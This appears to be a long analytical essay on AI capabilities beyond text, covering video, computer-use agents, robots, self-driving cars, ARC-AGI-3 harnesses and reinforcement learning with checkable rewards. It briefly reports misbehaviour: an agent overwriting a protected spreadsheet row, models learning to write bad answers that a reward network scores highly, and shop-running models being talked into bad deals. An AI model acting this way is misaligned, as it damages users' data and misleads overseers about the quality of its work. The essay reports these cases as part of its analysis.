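Longer videos are only slightly harder for models to answer questions about. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A question about an hour of film may depend on three or four moments, and METR suspects that the number of steps needed to answer a question doesn't grow with the length of the video.

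A model that can answer questions about what happened in a video may not know what is physically possible. In February 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues, including LeCun, tested for this knowledge with pairs of clips, one of which showed something impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. They had a V-JEPA model, built on LeCun's alternative to language models, predict each clip, and they counted the one it predicted worse as its choice for the impossible clip. On one set of clips it chose correctly 98% of the time. Multimodal language models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than guessing.

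This is some of the best evidence for LeCun's position, and French Tech Journal reported that at the RAISE Summit he cited V-JEPA's ability to spot impossible events as an achievement. But in June 2025 Meta released IntPhys 2, which has more complex scenes, and reported that current video models performed at or close to chance on it, while people were almost always right. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also several generations old.

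### Using a computer by sight

Using a computer is partly a text task, but a model that works from screenshots also has to find buttons, read layouts and click in the right place. On the first version of OSWorld, a test of such work released in 2024, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model 12.24%, according to systems-analysis.ru. Claude Fable 5 scored 85.0% on a corrected version, according to the Kimi K3 card, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that several developers report scores above the human level.

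Those tasks took people about two minutes each. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) replaced them with 108 longer ones, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim on an old-fashioned website. It has to read the rules in a PDF, find the receipts in an email account, match them against bank records and look up an employee number in an earlier claim. While it works, a new email may arrive that changes what it should claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, it should ask the user.

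Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The test measures the share of tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint, and it also gives a partial score, which is the average share of checkpoints passed. An agent that passed 24 of 27 checkpoints in every task would have a partial score of 89% but would finish no tasks. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results, finishing 20.6% of tasks and getting a partial score of 54.8%.

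Astra's 72.6% is a partial score, and it covers only the tasks that work without an internet connection. On the same subset, OpenAI reports 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI estimates that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. Astra is clearly better than its predecessor and probably faster than a person, but it may still leave many tasks unfinished.

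Some failures on OSWorld 2.0 come from sight and timing. In a travel-booking task, an advertisement drifts across the screen. The agent sees the close button in a screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. A person would close the advertisement easily. In another task, agents read an engineering drawing and built a bracket that looked plausible but had the wrong geometry. Of the tasks a skilled person could finish in under half an hour, only 11% were also easy for the agents, and 44% were hard. The researchers attribute this mainly to tasks that require reacting quickly or looking at the finished result.

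Most failures, however, were unrelated to sight. Agents forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. An office worker who received everything as text could fail in the same ways. Only six of the 108 tasks involve a screen whose contents keep moving.

The agents also avoided the screen when they could. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces. This sometimes worked well, but in one task it edited a spreadsheet's raw data and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort evenly between code and the visible interface, at about 37% each, and finished more tasks, 18.2% against 13.0%. The preference for text therefore varies between models, and it didn't lead to especially good results on this test.

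### METR's comparison across fields

METR compares fields by how long a task can be before a model starts to fail. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. For a task that takes a person $t$ minutes, METR's method assumes a chance of success of roughly

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}},$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When METR had only an overall score for a benchmark, it set $\beta$ to 0.6, the average from its software tasks.

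In July 2025, METR found that the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics contests and science questions, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use. By the formula, a model with a software horizon of 100 minutes and a computer-use horizon of 2 minutes has an 83% chance of finishing a 16-minute programming task and a 14% chance of finishing a 16-minute desktop task.

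Computer use was still improving, though. The horizons were growing at similar rates, and METR put computer use about two years behind. That lag is consistent with the gap in horizon length, because a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years.

Poor sight explains only part of the gap. OSWorld reports that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined, and METR considers this a possible explanation for the gap. But METR found a similar gap on WebArena, where models could read the underlying text of each web page. If text were all that models needed, their results on WebArena should have been closer to their results on programming tasks.

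Models have since become much better at clicking. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests how well a model locates small items in professional software, OpenAI reports 92.7% for Astra and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A January note from METR (2026) repeated the figure of 40 to 100 times and named poor perception as one cause. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid work.

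OSWorld 2.0 allows a rough update. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than about 2 hours 45 minutes. Their time horizons on tasks this demanding must therefore have been well below 45 minutes. Forty-five minutes is much longer than the two-minute tasks that leading models now usually finish on the first OSWorld.

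### How a language model moves a robot

A robot arm needs numbers, such as how far to move its hand in each direction. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, produced them with a multimodal model in the simplest possible way, by treating movements as words. It divided the range of each movement into 256 steps, so that an action became a string of eight whole numbers:

`1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217`

The developers trained the model on ordinary pictures and text together with recordings of robots. In use, it took in a camera image and an instruction, wrote eight numbers, and then repeated this with a new image. The first number determined whether the robot continued or stopped. The next three moved the hand, the three after that rotated it, and the last one opened or closed the gripper.

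Newer systems usually add a separate network for movement. In π0, which the company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2024, this network takes in the multimodal model's internal representation of the scene. It starts from random numbers and refines them into a sequence of 50 movements, much as a diffusion model refines noise into a picture. This method is faster than writing out each movement as text, and the motion is smoother.

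Pretraining on text and pictures from the web helped RT-2 handle situations missing from its robot recordings. It succeeded in 62% of them, compared with 32% for an earlier system without this pretraining. When asked for something that could serve as a hammer, it picked up a rock. But RT-2's developers reported that it learned no new movements from the web. It could only apply the movements in its robot data to new objects and purposes.

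### Robots in unfamiliar homes

In April 2025, Physical Intelligence described tests of a successor, π0.5, in homes the robot had never been in. The robot put dishes in the sink, wiped up spills and tidied bedrooms, sometimes working for 10 to 15 minutes, but it also made mistakes. The training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing chores in roughly 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. As the company added homes to the training data, the robot did better in new ones. Without the web data, it had more trouble with unfamiliar kinds of objects.

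In January 2026 the company Figure showed a humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in one run of about four minutes, without human control. LeCun asks for a robot that can do this the first time, in any kitchen, and one successful run doesn't show that. In July he still said there were no domestic robots. His own approach, JEPA, hasn't solved the problem either, since even the newer robots that use it fail at more than half of long tasks.

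### A general model in charge of a robot

In autumn 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in practical jobs, ran an experiment called Butter-Bench in which an ordinary language model directed a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera. The harness handled the driving, so the model only had to decide where to go and what to do. To deliver butter in an office, the model had to find the parcels, work out which one probably contained butter, notice that the person who wanted it had moved, and wait until that person had taken it.

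Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at directing the robot, completing 40% of the tasks, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 37% and GPT-5 with 30%. Three people directing the same robot averaged 95%, losing points mostly for driving it away before anyone had confirmed receiving the butter. A Gemini model trained specially for robotics did worse than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one run, Claude kept turning the robot until it lost track of which way the robot was facing.

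People used the same wheels and camera, so the hardware can't explain the gap between 40% and 95%. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may do much better, as they did on BabyVision. METR's January note reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same generation, had a time horizon of only about two minutes at making coffee in the real world.

### The teenager learning to drive

LeCun is right that no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, but Waymo has carried passengers without anyone in the driver's seat since 2020, within areas it has chosen. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles this way. The company reports that they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

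By spring 2020, Waymo's cars had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and 15 billion in simulation. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is 800,000 hours on roads and 600 million in simulation. The road driving alone is 40,000 times the 20 hours that LeCun estimates a teenager needs. Much of Waymo's driving was for testing, so these totals overstate how much the software needed in order to learn, but the gap is still very large.

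But a teenager isn't a very good driver after 20 hours. Per mile, American drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes as older ones. Waymo used its hours of driving to reach a level of safety that most people never reach. A fair comparison would use the amount of driving a machine needs to become as good as a beginner, but nobody seems to have measured this.

The teenager has one clear advantage over self-driving cars, which is coping with situations that the lessons didn't cover. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off many traffic lights. Most human drivers coped, though not smoothly. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark light as a stop sign, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that cars were left standing at junctions, and the company suspended the service.

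More data also doesn't guarantee quick progress. METR estimated in 2025 that the time horizon of Tesla's driver-assistance system, which learns from a very large fleet of cars, was doubling about 0.6 times a year. Time horizons on software tasks were doubling about three times a year.

Waymo's service doesn't run on a chatbot, so its record is only indirect evidence about language models. In 2024, the company's researchers tested EMMA, a Gemini model they had trained to take camera images and write the car's next positions as coordinates in plain text. It planned routes about as well as specialised systems on standard tests. But it was too slow and needed too much computing power to run in a car, and it could process only a few images at a time.

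### Hardware, architecture and data

Bad hardware can't explain failures on BabyVision or OSWorld, because neither involves a body, and Butter-Bench rules it out as the explanation for a wheeled robot's failures. Hardware matters more for hands. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried 1X's household robot NEO in October 2025, it took about five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher, even with a person controlling it remotely. LeCun says engineers can already build a body as capable as a cat's. That may be true of running and jumping, but it seems too generous about hands.

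The evidence that the architecture is unsuitable is strongest where researchers have found the mechanism behind a failure. An encoder that blurs fine stripes, a language model that loses count when shapes share a token, and an agent that acts on old screenshots all have designs that don't suit their tasks. But these faults seem fixable. Enlarging the picture helps with the first two, and faster agents should help with the third. None of these faults requires abandoning language models, which is what LeCun recommends. Garrido's clips support his more basic objection, that such models can't learn how the physical world behaves, but the test would need to be repeated with models from 2026 because other visual weaknesses of the older models have faded so quickly.

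Missing data explains more of the weakness in physical tasks than any other factor. A robot with 400 hours of household practice has had a fortieth of the 16,000 waking hours of a four-year-old, and π0.5 improved steadily as its developers added more homes to its training data. RT-2 could draw on a great deal of writing about hammers, but on very few recordings of robot arms using them. Driving is the hardest case to explain this way, because the companies have plenty of recordings and progress has still been slow. But even there, the cars lack experience of rare events, such as a city where the traffic lights have gone out. If data is the main obstacle, the narrowness argument is partly right about what today's models can't do, but wrong to blame the lack of a way to write the problems down. A robot began to manage tidying unfamiliar bedrooms after practising in a hundred others, although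 nobody has written down how to do it.

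## Learning unfamiliar games without instructions

By Chollet's definition, Physical Intelligence's robot would be more intelligent if it had learned to tidy unfamiliar bedrooms after practising in two or three homes instead of about a hundred. ARC Prize measures this kind of efficiency by counting how many moves people and models need in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions.

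### The games and the abilities they test

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares, each in one of 16 colours. A game may use up to five keys, an undo command and a click on any square. Nobody explains what the keys do, which shapes matter or what counts as winning. A model is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and how to send its moves. Nothing happens while the player is thinking, so quick reflexes don't help.

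In a public game called ls20, the player steers a piece through a maze. When the piece lands on a certain switch, an icon on the other side of the screen changes (Banwait 2026, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*). A player who watches only the piece will conclude that the switch does nothing.

ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), names four abilities that the games test:

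- Exploration is trying actions to find out what they do.
- Modelling is turning those observations into rules that predict what will happen next.
- Goal-setting is working out which situation to aim for.
- Planning and execution is finding moves that lead there, and changing the plan when something unexpected happens.

The designers used no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go", so that schooling and culture wouldn't help. Players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. The designers also wanted every game to be new. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate programs.

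Twenty-five of the 135 games are public. The other 110 are secret, harder, and built mostly on different mechanics, so practice on the public ones should be of limited use. ARC Prize tests companies' models on 55 of the secret games and keeps the other 55 for a competition.

### How moves become a score

Ten members of the public try each game, and ARC Prize keeps it only if at least two of them finish. For each level, it ranks the people who completed it by number of moves and takes one from the middle, such as the third best of five, as the human baseline. A model that completes the level scores

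$$S = \min\left(1.15,\; \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right),$$

where $h$ is the baseline number of moves and $a$ is the model's. Reasoning and running code cost nothing, because only moves in the game count. Squaring makes wasted moves expensive, so a model that takes 100 moves where the baseline is 10 gets 1% for that level. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on.

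Here is an invented game with three levels (the real ones have at least six):

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Model's moves | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 25% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 80 | 25% |

The score for the game is (1 × 25% + 2 × 100% + 3 × 25%) / 6, or 50%. If the model had never finished level 3, it would have scored 37.5%.

A score of 50% doesn't mean that a model solved half the levels. A typical person scores below 100%, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve all of the games, it means that at least two out of ten testers finished each one.

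### The earlier ARC puzzles

The games are the third test in a series. The first two, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025), consist of static puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People spend about 30 seconds on average on a puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and about five minutes on one in ARC-AGI-2.

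| Test | Earlier result | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (best competition entry, 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 100% |

The latest scores are from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the 24% is from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had.

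High scores on the puzzles have since become weaker evidence of that ability. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received a puzzle as plain numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. Its reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. ARC Prize concludes that the model had seen a lot of ARC material in training. ARC Prize also suspects that developers, on purpose or not, had trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles.

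Skill at the puzzles also doesn't guarantee skill at the games. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

### From 7.8% to 100% in five months

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the secret games in July 2026. This puzzled OpenAI, because Sol had done well at other games. It had finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen, and it had beaten a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after Sol's training data ended.

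On 29 July OpenAI published an explanation, saying that ARC Prize's harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 squares, so at one character per square the record could hold about 42 frames. The sixth level of one public game takes people about 50 moves, so by the end a model could no longer see how the level began.

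OpenAI built a harness that kept the model's reasoning and used compaction, which summarises the older part of a long record instead of deleting it. With this harness, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the reply from ARC Prize, which said that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

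When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, ARC Prize published scores for two harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the Standard harness as one that carries forward notes the model has chosen to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning state and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize announced its results for the year on 4 December, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports both scores for some newer models:

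| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | not listed |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness changes which model comes first. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the Standard harness but trails it by two points in the adapter.

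These models use moves efficiently, which is all the score measures. Astra's score of 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize designed the games to take a person about 20 minutes at most.

### Whether the model or the harness deserves the credit

Constantin points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. The adapter had no private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so most of the gain probably came from its fuller record of the game.

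ARC Prize's other figures fit this explanation. Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort in the Standard harness, but 98.4% and 98.6% in the adapter. A model that keeps losing track of the rules has to work them out again, so extra reasoning partly makes up for missing memory.

Constantin is also right that comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, as many people did, mixes a change of model with a change of harness. But her headline goes too far, because changing the model made a large difference whether or not the harness preserved its reasoning. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7% two months later. With reasoning preserved, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games and Astra scored 99.9% on the harder secret ones.

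The adapter also contains no advice about the games. It lets a model remember what it has seen and thought, as every human tester could, so the higher score seems the better measure of how well these systems learn a game. The Standard score is still useful for showing how well a model chooses what to write down when it keeps only its notes from one move to the next.

Some harnesses do much more than preserve memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one, Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It makes a model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan its moves. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, up from 13.3% in the official harness with the same weights. Games that went badly got a second run with more reasoning, and the better score counted. People supplied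 part of the method, so less of the credit for the result belongs to Sol.

Methods designed for particular games may fail on others. In ARC Prize's own tests, a specially built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

### Astra's shorthand

Schema's designers told models to write down the rules. Astra did something similar in ARC Prize's general-purpose harnesses. According to ARC Prize, it represented each game's mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the situation and planning moves.

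*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a note that Astra wrote about a game called s5i5. The note begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…" and records the level, the direction a central hub is facing and the lengths of the mechanisms. Astra also listed what each control does. The game has no words in it, so Astra must have come up with "hub" and "q2" itself.

Suppose a game is shown on a grid of 4,096 squares in 16 colours. It has a hub that can face four ways and three arms that can each have eight lengths. The grid can show $16^{4096}$ different pictures, or about $10^{4932}$, but the game has only 4 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 2,048 possible situations, and a few symbols are enough to identify each one. A player who has found the four quantities that matter, the hub's direction and the three arm lengths, can plan with them and ignore the rest of the grid.

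### What the model receives

The model receives the games as text, while human testers see them on a screen. OpenAI says each action returns a text version of the frame and the current level, and Zeng and colleagues describe the frame as a 64 by 64 grid of colour numbers. Astra's scores therefore don't show whether it could play by sight.

Text may be the harder format here. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of the game ls20, which takes people about 10 moves. Given the grid as numbers, the model used 200 to 300 moves, kept running into walls and never finished. Given a picture, it finished in 12 to 24 moves. It needed 12 when it also had a list of the objects and how they relate, and 6 when it could write Python as well. Banwait ran each version only once, so the exact figures mean little, but the difference between numbers and a picture is very large.

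A likely reason is that shapes are hard to see in a list of numbers. A square and the one directly below it touch on the screen but are 64 numbers apart in the text. Banwait concludes that perception, rather than planning, limits models in these games. ARC Prize argues that the format isn't the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 got its 97.1% with the same format. Both claims can be true if a good harness helps the model find the shapes in the numbers, for example by writing code.

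This gives no support to the strict input reading, since a problem can arrive as text and still be almost unreadable.

### Inventing a notation or finding one

Astra's shorthand supports a generous view of language models. The raw grid of an ARC game poses a smaller version of the same problem as a printed-out video of a wobbling ladder, because no one has marked the player's piece, the goal or the walls. Banwait also had Gemini play a later level of ls20 with and without a briefing on what each shape did. Gemini finished in six moves with the briefing, but without it used up its whole budget on shapes that did nothing. In that one trial, working out what mattered was the hard part. Astra worked out what mattered in games it had not seen and wrote it down in a notation that nobody had given it.

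A sceptic can answer that the games had a good notation to find. Each game is a computer program, so a complete description of it in symbols exists before anyone plays. A game frame has only one of the three difficulties that LeCun sees in real signals, which is the large number of separate values. Each square has one of a fixed set of colours, with nothing in between and no camera noise. ARC Prize designed the games this way because it wanted them to test reasoning rather than perception. Nobody knows whether a physical object such as a ladder has an equally compact description.

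Both views seem right about different things. The results count against the idea that models need people to supply the notation. If the games were new to the models, the results also count against the idea that models succeed only because they trained on similar problems. It is hard to check whether the games were new, because developers could have trained their models on similar games they made themselves, as ARC Prize suspects they did with the puzzles.

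The reasoning reading is still tenable, since manipulating symbols is enough to win these games. But it now has to allow that models can sometimes find the symbols themselves, so it implies a much looser limit on models than it did for chess. A harder test would keep the hidden rules but show the games through a camera, with pieces that slide any distance and slow down through friction. If a model still found a notation good enough to plan with, that would be strong evidence against the reasoning reading.

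### Marcus's reaction

Marcus wrote his post on the day Astra launched and described the post as very tentative. For nearly a decade, he has campaigned for symbolic world models, which describe a situation in explicit symbols that a system can manipulate. He found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product now creates them.

Marcus has good grounds for saying that such symbols are useful. It is less clear whether Astra also vindicates building symbolic machinery into a system, because its shorthand could be text that a neural network learned to write. He complains that outsiders know too little about how Astra works.

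He says the key question is how robust the ability is. He doesn't consider success on ARC proof of AGI, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Since then, models from Google and Anthropic have also passed 97%, so Astra isn't the only model with this ability. But they did so on the same kind of game, which leaves his question about other tasks open.

*On Progress Toward AGI* lists the ten tasks in Gary Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage. One is to master the basics of "almost any new video game" within minutes or hours. Astra has come much closer to this than any system had when they made the bet in December 2024, but most video games move in real time, and many are in three dimensions.

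### Agents that keep their rules in files

ARC Prize's competition has much tighter limits. An entry must play the secret games in nine hours on a single graphics processor without internet access, so it can't use Astra. The winner of the first milestone prize scored 1.21%, according to Banwait, whose own system later reached 16.53%. Tufa Labs won with 72.56% in the final results on 4 December. That is higher than Astra's September score in the Standard harness, though the secret games were different.

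*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. It used the same open model as Banwait's entry, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, compressed to fit the hardware. Each agent tries a few moves at a time to test an idea about the rules. It then records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files, which remain available when the conversation grows too long for the model to read at once. Without the list of rejected ideas, the model might retry one it had forgotten.

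This system doesn't change the model's weights in response to the test games. One submission used weights that Frieder had improved beforehand with reinforcement learning, and he credits the result to many such choices together. Still, the entry shows that a model can learn a game through notes alone. The first prize for papers also went to work on memory, in which Alexis Fox and co-authors gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search the record with code.

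In the puzzle competition, Yi-Chia Chen won the Grand Prize with 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 (EconoTimes, *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). ARC Prize is now developing ARC-AGI-4, which it aims to release in early 2027. The test will require solvers to come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

### Whether the learning lasts

ARC-AGI-3 measures learning within a single game, where later levels depend on what the player learned on earlier ones. But a model's weights stay the same while it plays, and when the game ends, its reasoning and summaries are lost unless the harness saves them. Success at these games therefore doesn't answer a common objection to calling language models generally intelligent, which is that they don't learn anything lasting from experience. *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories.

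*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested the objection directly by giving models a series of 200 puzzles based on 25 rules from ARC-AGI-1. Each rule came up eight times, often after long gaps and always with a new grid. On each puzzle, a model could ask for up to eight worked examples and guess wrong up to eight times. It lost one point for each example or wrong guess, and 16 points for failing the puzzle.

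Afterwards they took two further measurements, one on new puzzles that used the same 25 rules and one on 100 puzzles with rules the model had never met. They compared the cost $U$ with the cost $U_0$ for the same system when they wiped its memory before every puzzle:

$$\text{share saved} = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0}.$$

A system that used to spend eight points per puzzle and now spends six has saved 25%. These are some of the results:

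| What the system kept | Model | Saved on the same rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | GLM-5.3 Flash | 12% | 0% |
| The worked examples it had paid for | GLM-5.3 Flash | 44% | −2% |
| Notes, with expert instructions on what to store | GLM-5.3 Flash | 74% | 7% |
| A program for each rule | GLM-5.3 Flash | 81% | 5% |
| Changes to its weights | Qwen3.5-9B | 57% | 29% |

When GLM chose what to write down, its notes saved less than replaying the old examples. Good instructions closed this gap on rules it had already seen. On new rules, no form of notes or stored programs in the table gave a saving that Lenton and colleagues could distinguish from zero. Only changing the weights clearly helped. This makes sense because a program that mirrors a grid doesn't help with a counting puzzle, while training can change how a model approaches any puzzle.

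In this experiment, it made a large difference whether a system learned by changing its weights or by writing notes, a distinction Brockman treats as a detail. However, the models were much weaker than Astra, and a stronger one might write notes about how to solve puzzles in general. The results also come from static puzzles, since Lenton and colleagues have only early results for the games.

Qwen learned by imitating the stronger GLM, which had received expert guidance, rather than from its own experience as a person does. Lenton and colleagues also tried forms of reinforcement learning and self-teaching, but these failed. Developers do make lasting improvements to models through reinforcement learning, but they do so before release and with far more than 200 puzzles.

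## Is it text, or checkable answers and plentiful data?

Language models' success in code, mathematics and board games can't show that text is the reason they succeed, because these fields also offer quick automatic checks and plentiful training material. A test suite can show within seconds whether a program works, but nobody can tell that quickly whether a business plan is sound.

### How training with verifiable rewards works

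DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, described a widely copied method of reinforcement learning when it released its R1 model in January 2025. In outline, it works like this:

1. Developers collect problems that a program can mark, such as sums with known answers or coding tasks with tests.
2. The model writes several answers to the same problem, say eight, including its working.
3. The program gives each answer a reward, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
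4. The training software compares each reward with the average for the group.
5. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens in above-average answers become more likely and those in below-average answers less likely.
6. It repeats this with a very large number of other problems.

The comparison in step 4 is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the software makes the two right answers a good deal more likely.

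If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$. This is 99% when $p$ is one half, 8% when $p$ is 1%, and only 0.8% when $p$ is 0.1%. So the model must already succeed sometimes, and pretraining helps it do so. A model that has read a lot of code will sometimes write a working program, and training can then build on the programs that pass automatic checks.

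DeepSeek applied the method to a pretrained model without first showing it example solutions. The model's accuracy on the AIME, an American school mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers, rose from 15.6% to over 70%.

The time and money needed to check answers explain why the method favours some fields. Suppose training needs a million marked answers. A program that takes two seconds per answer can mark them all in about half an hour on 1,000 processors. Experts who take half an hour per answer and charge $50 an hour would cost $25 million. If the answers are predictions about an election six months away, no one can mark them until then, however much they spend.

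Developers can train a second network to imitate the experts' marks, which is inexpensive. But the model may then learn to write bad answers that this network marks highly, and DeepSeek avoided such networks in its experiment for that reason. A checking program with poor tests can also accept bad answers, though a proof checker is much less likely to do so.

The formula doesn't refer to text, and the reward could also be the score in a racing game. So if checkable answers explain the models' strengths, similar training should also work for tasks that have no notation.

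### Skills that developers add one at a time

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in fields where answers are harder to check. It found no speed-up on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual data. These programs are scored automatically, so checkable answers alone don't guarantee faster progress. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on this kind of task, in which models work without external tools, although it also had too little earlier data to be sure.

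Ng gives a similar account in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. To improve a model in a niche of finance or healthcare, he writes, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of text on it, remove duplicates and low-quality passages, and paraphrase the rest. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments where it practises a narrow set of tasks. If most skills arise this way, what models do well depends partly on what developers chose to pay for. Models would be best at programming because companies buy so much of it.

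This can't be the whole explanation, because models also do well at tasks nobody prepared them for. For example, training on code improved models' answers about photographs. Ng himself expects progress to come from both piecemeal work and limited generalisation.

### A table of text and checkability

Both explanations predict that models do well in fields that have a notation and quick checks, and poorly in fields that have neither, so fields with only one of these are more informative. In this table, "written" means that the problem can be given to the model as text without losing much that matters.

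| | Quick to check | Slow or hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Written | Code and mathematics: models match or beat skilled people | Forecasting: the best bots are level with professionals. Research judgement: models are behind people. Running a shop: profitable, but easily talked into bad deals |
| Not written | Video games and simulated control: specialised networks do very well, language models less so | Housework in unfamiliar homes: robots manage some of it, unreliably |

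Models should do well across the whole top row if text matters most, and down the whole left column if checkability matters most.

### Forecasting

Forecasts are slow to check, but the result is eventually clear. The questions and most of the relevant news are in writing.

The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, AI programs that research a question and submit a probability. For two competitors, its scoring comes down to

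$$100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}},$$

where each $p$ is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. If the bots said 70% and the professionals 80%, the bots score −13.4. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average scores:

| Period | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
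| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

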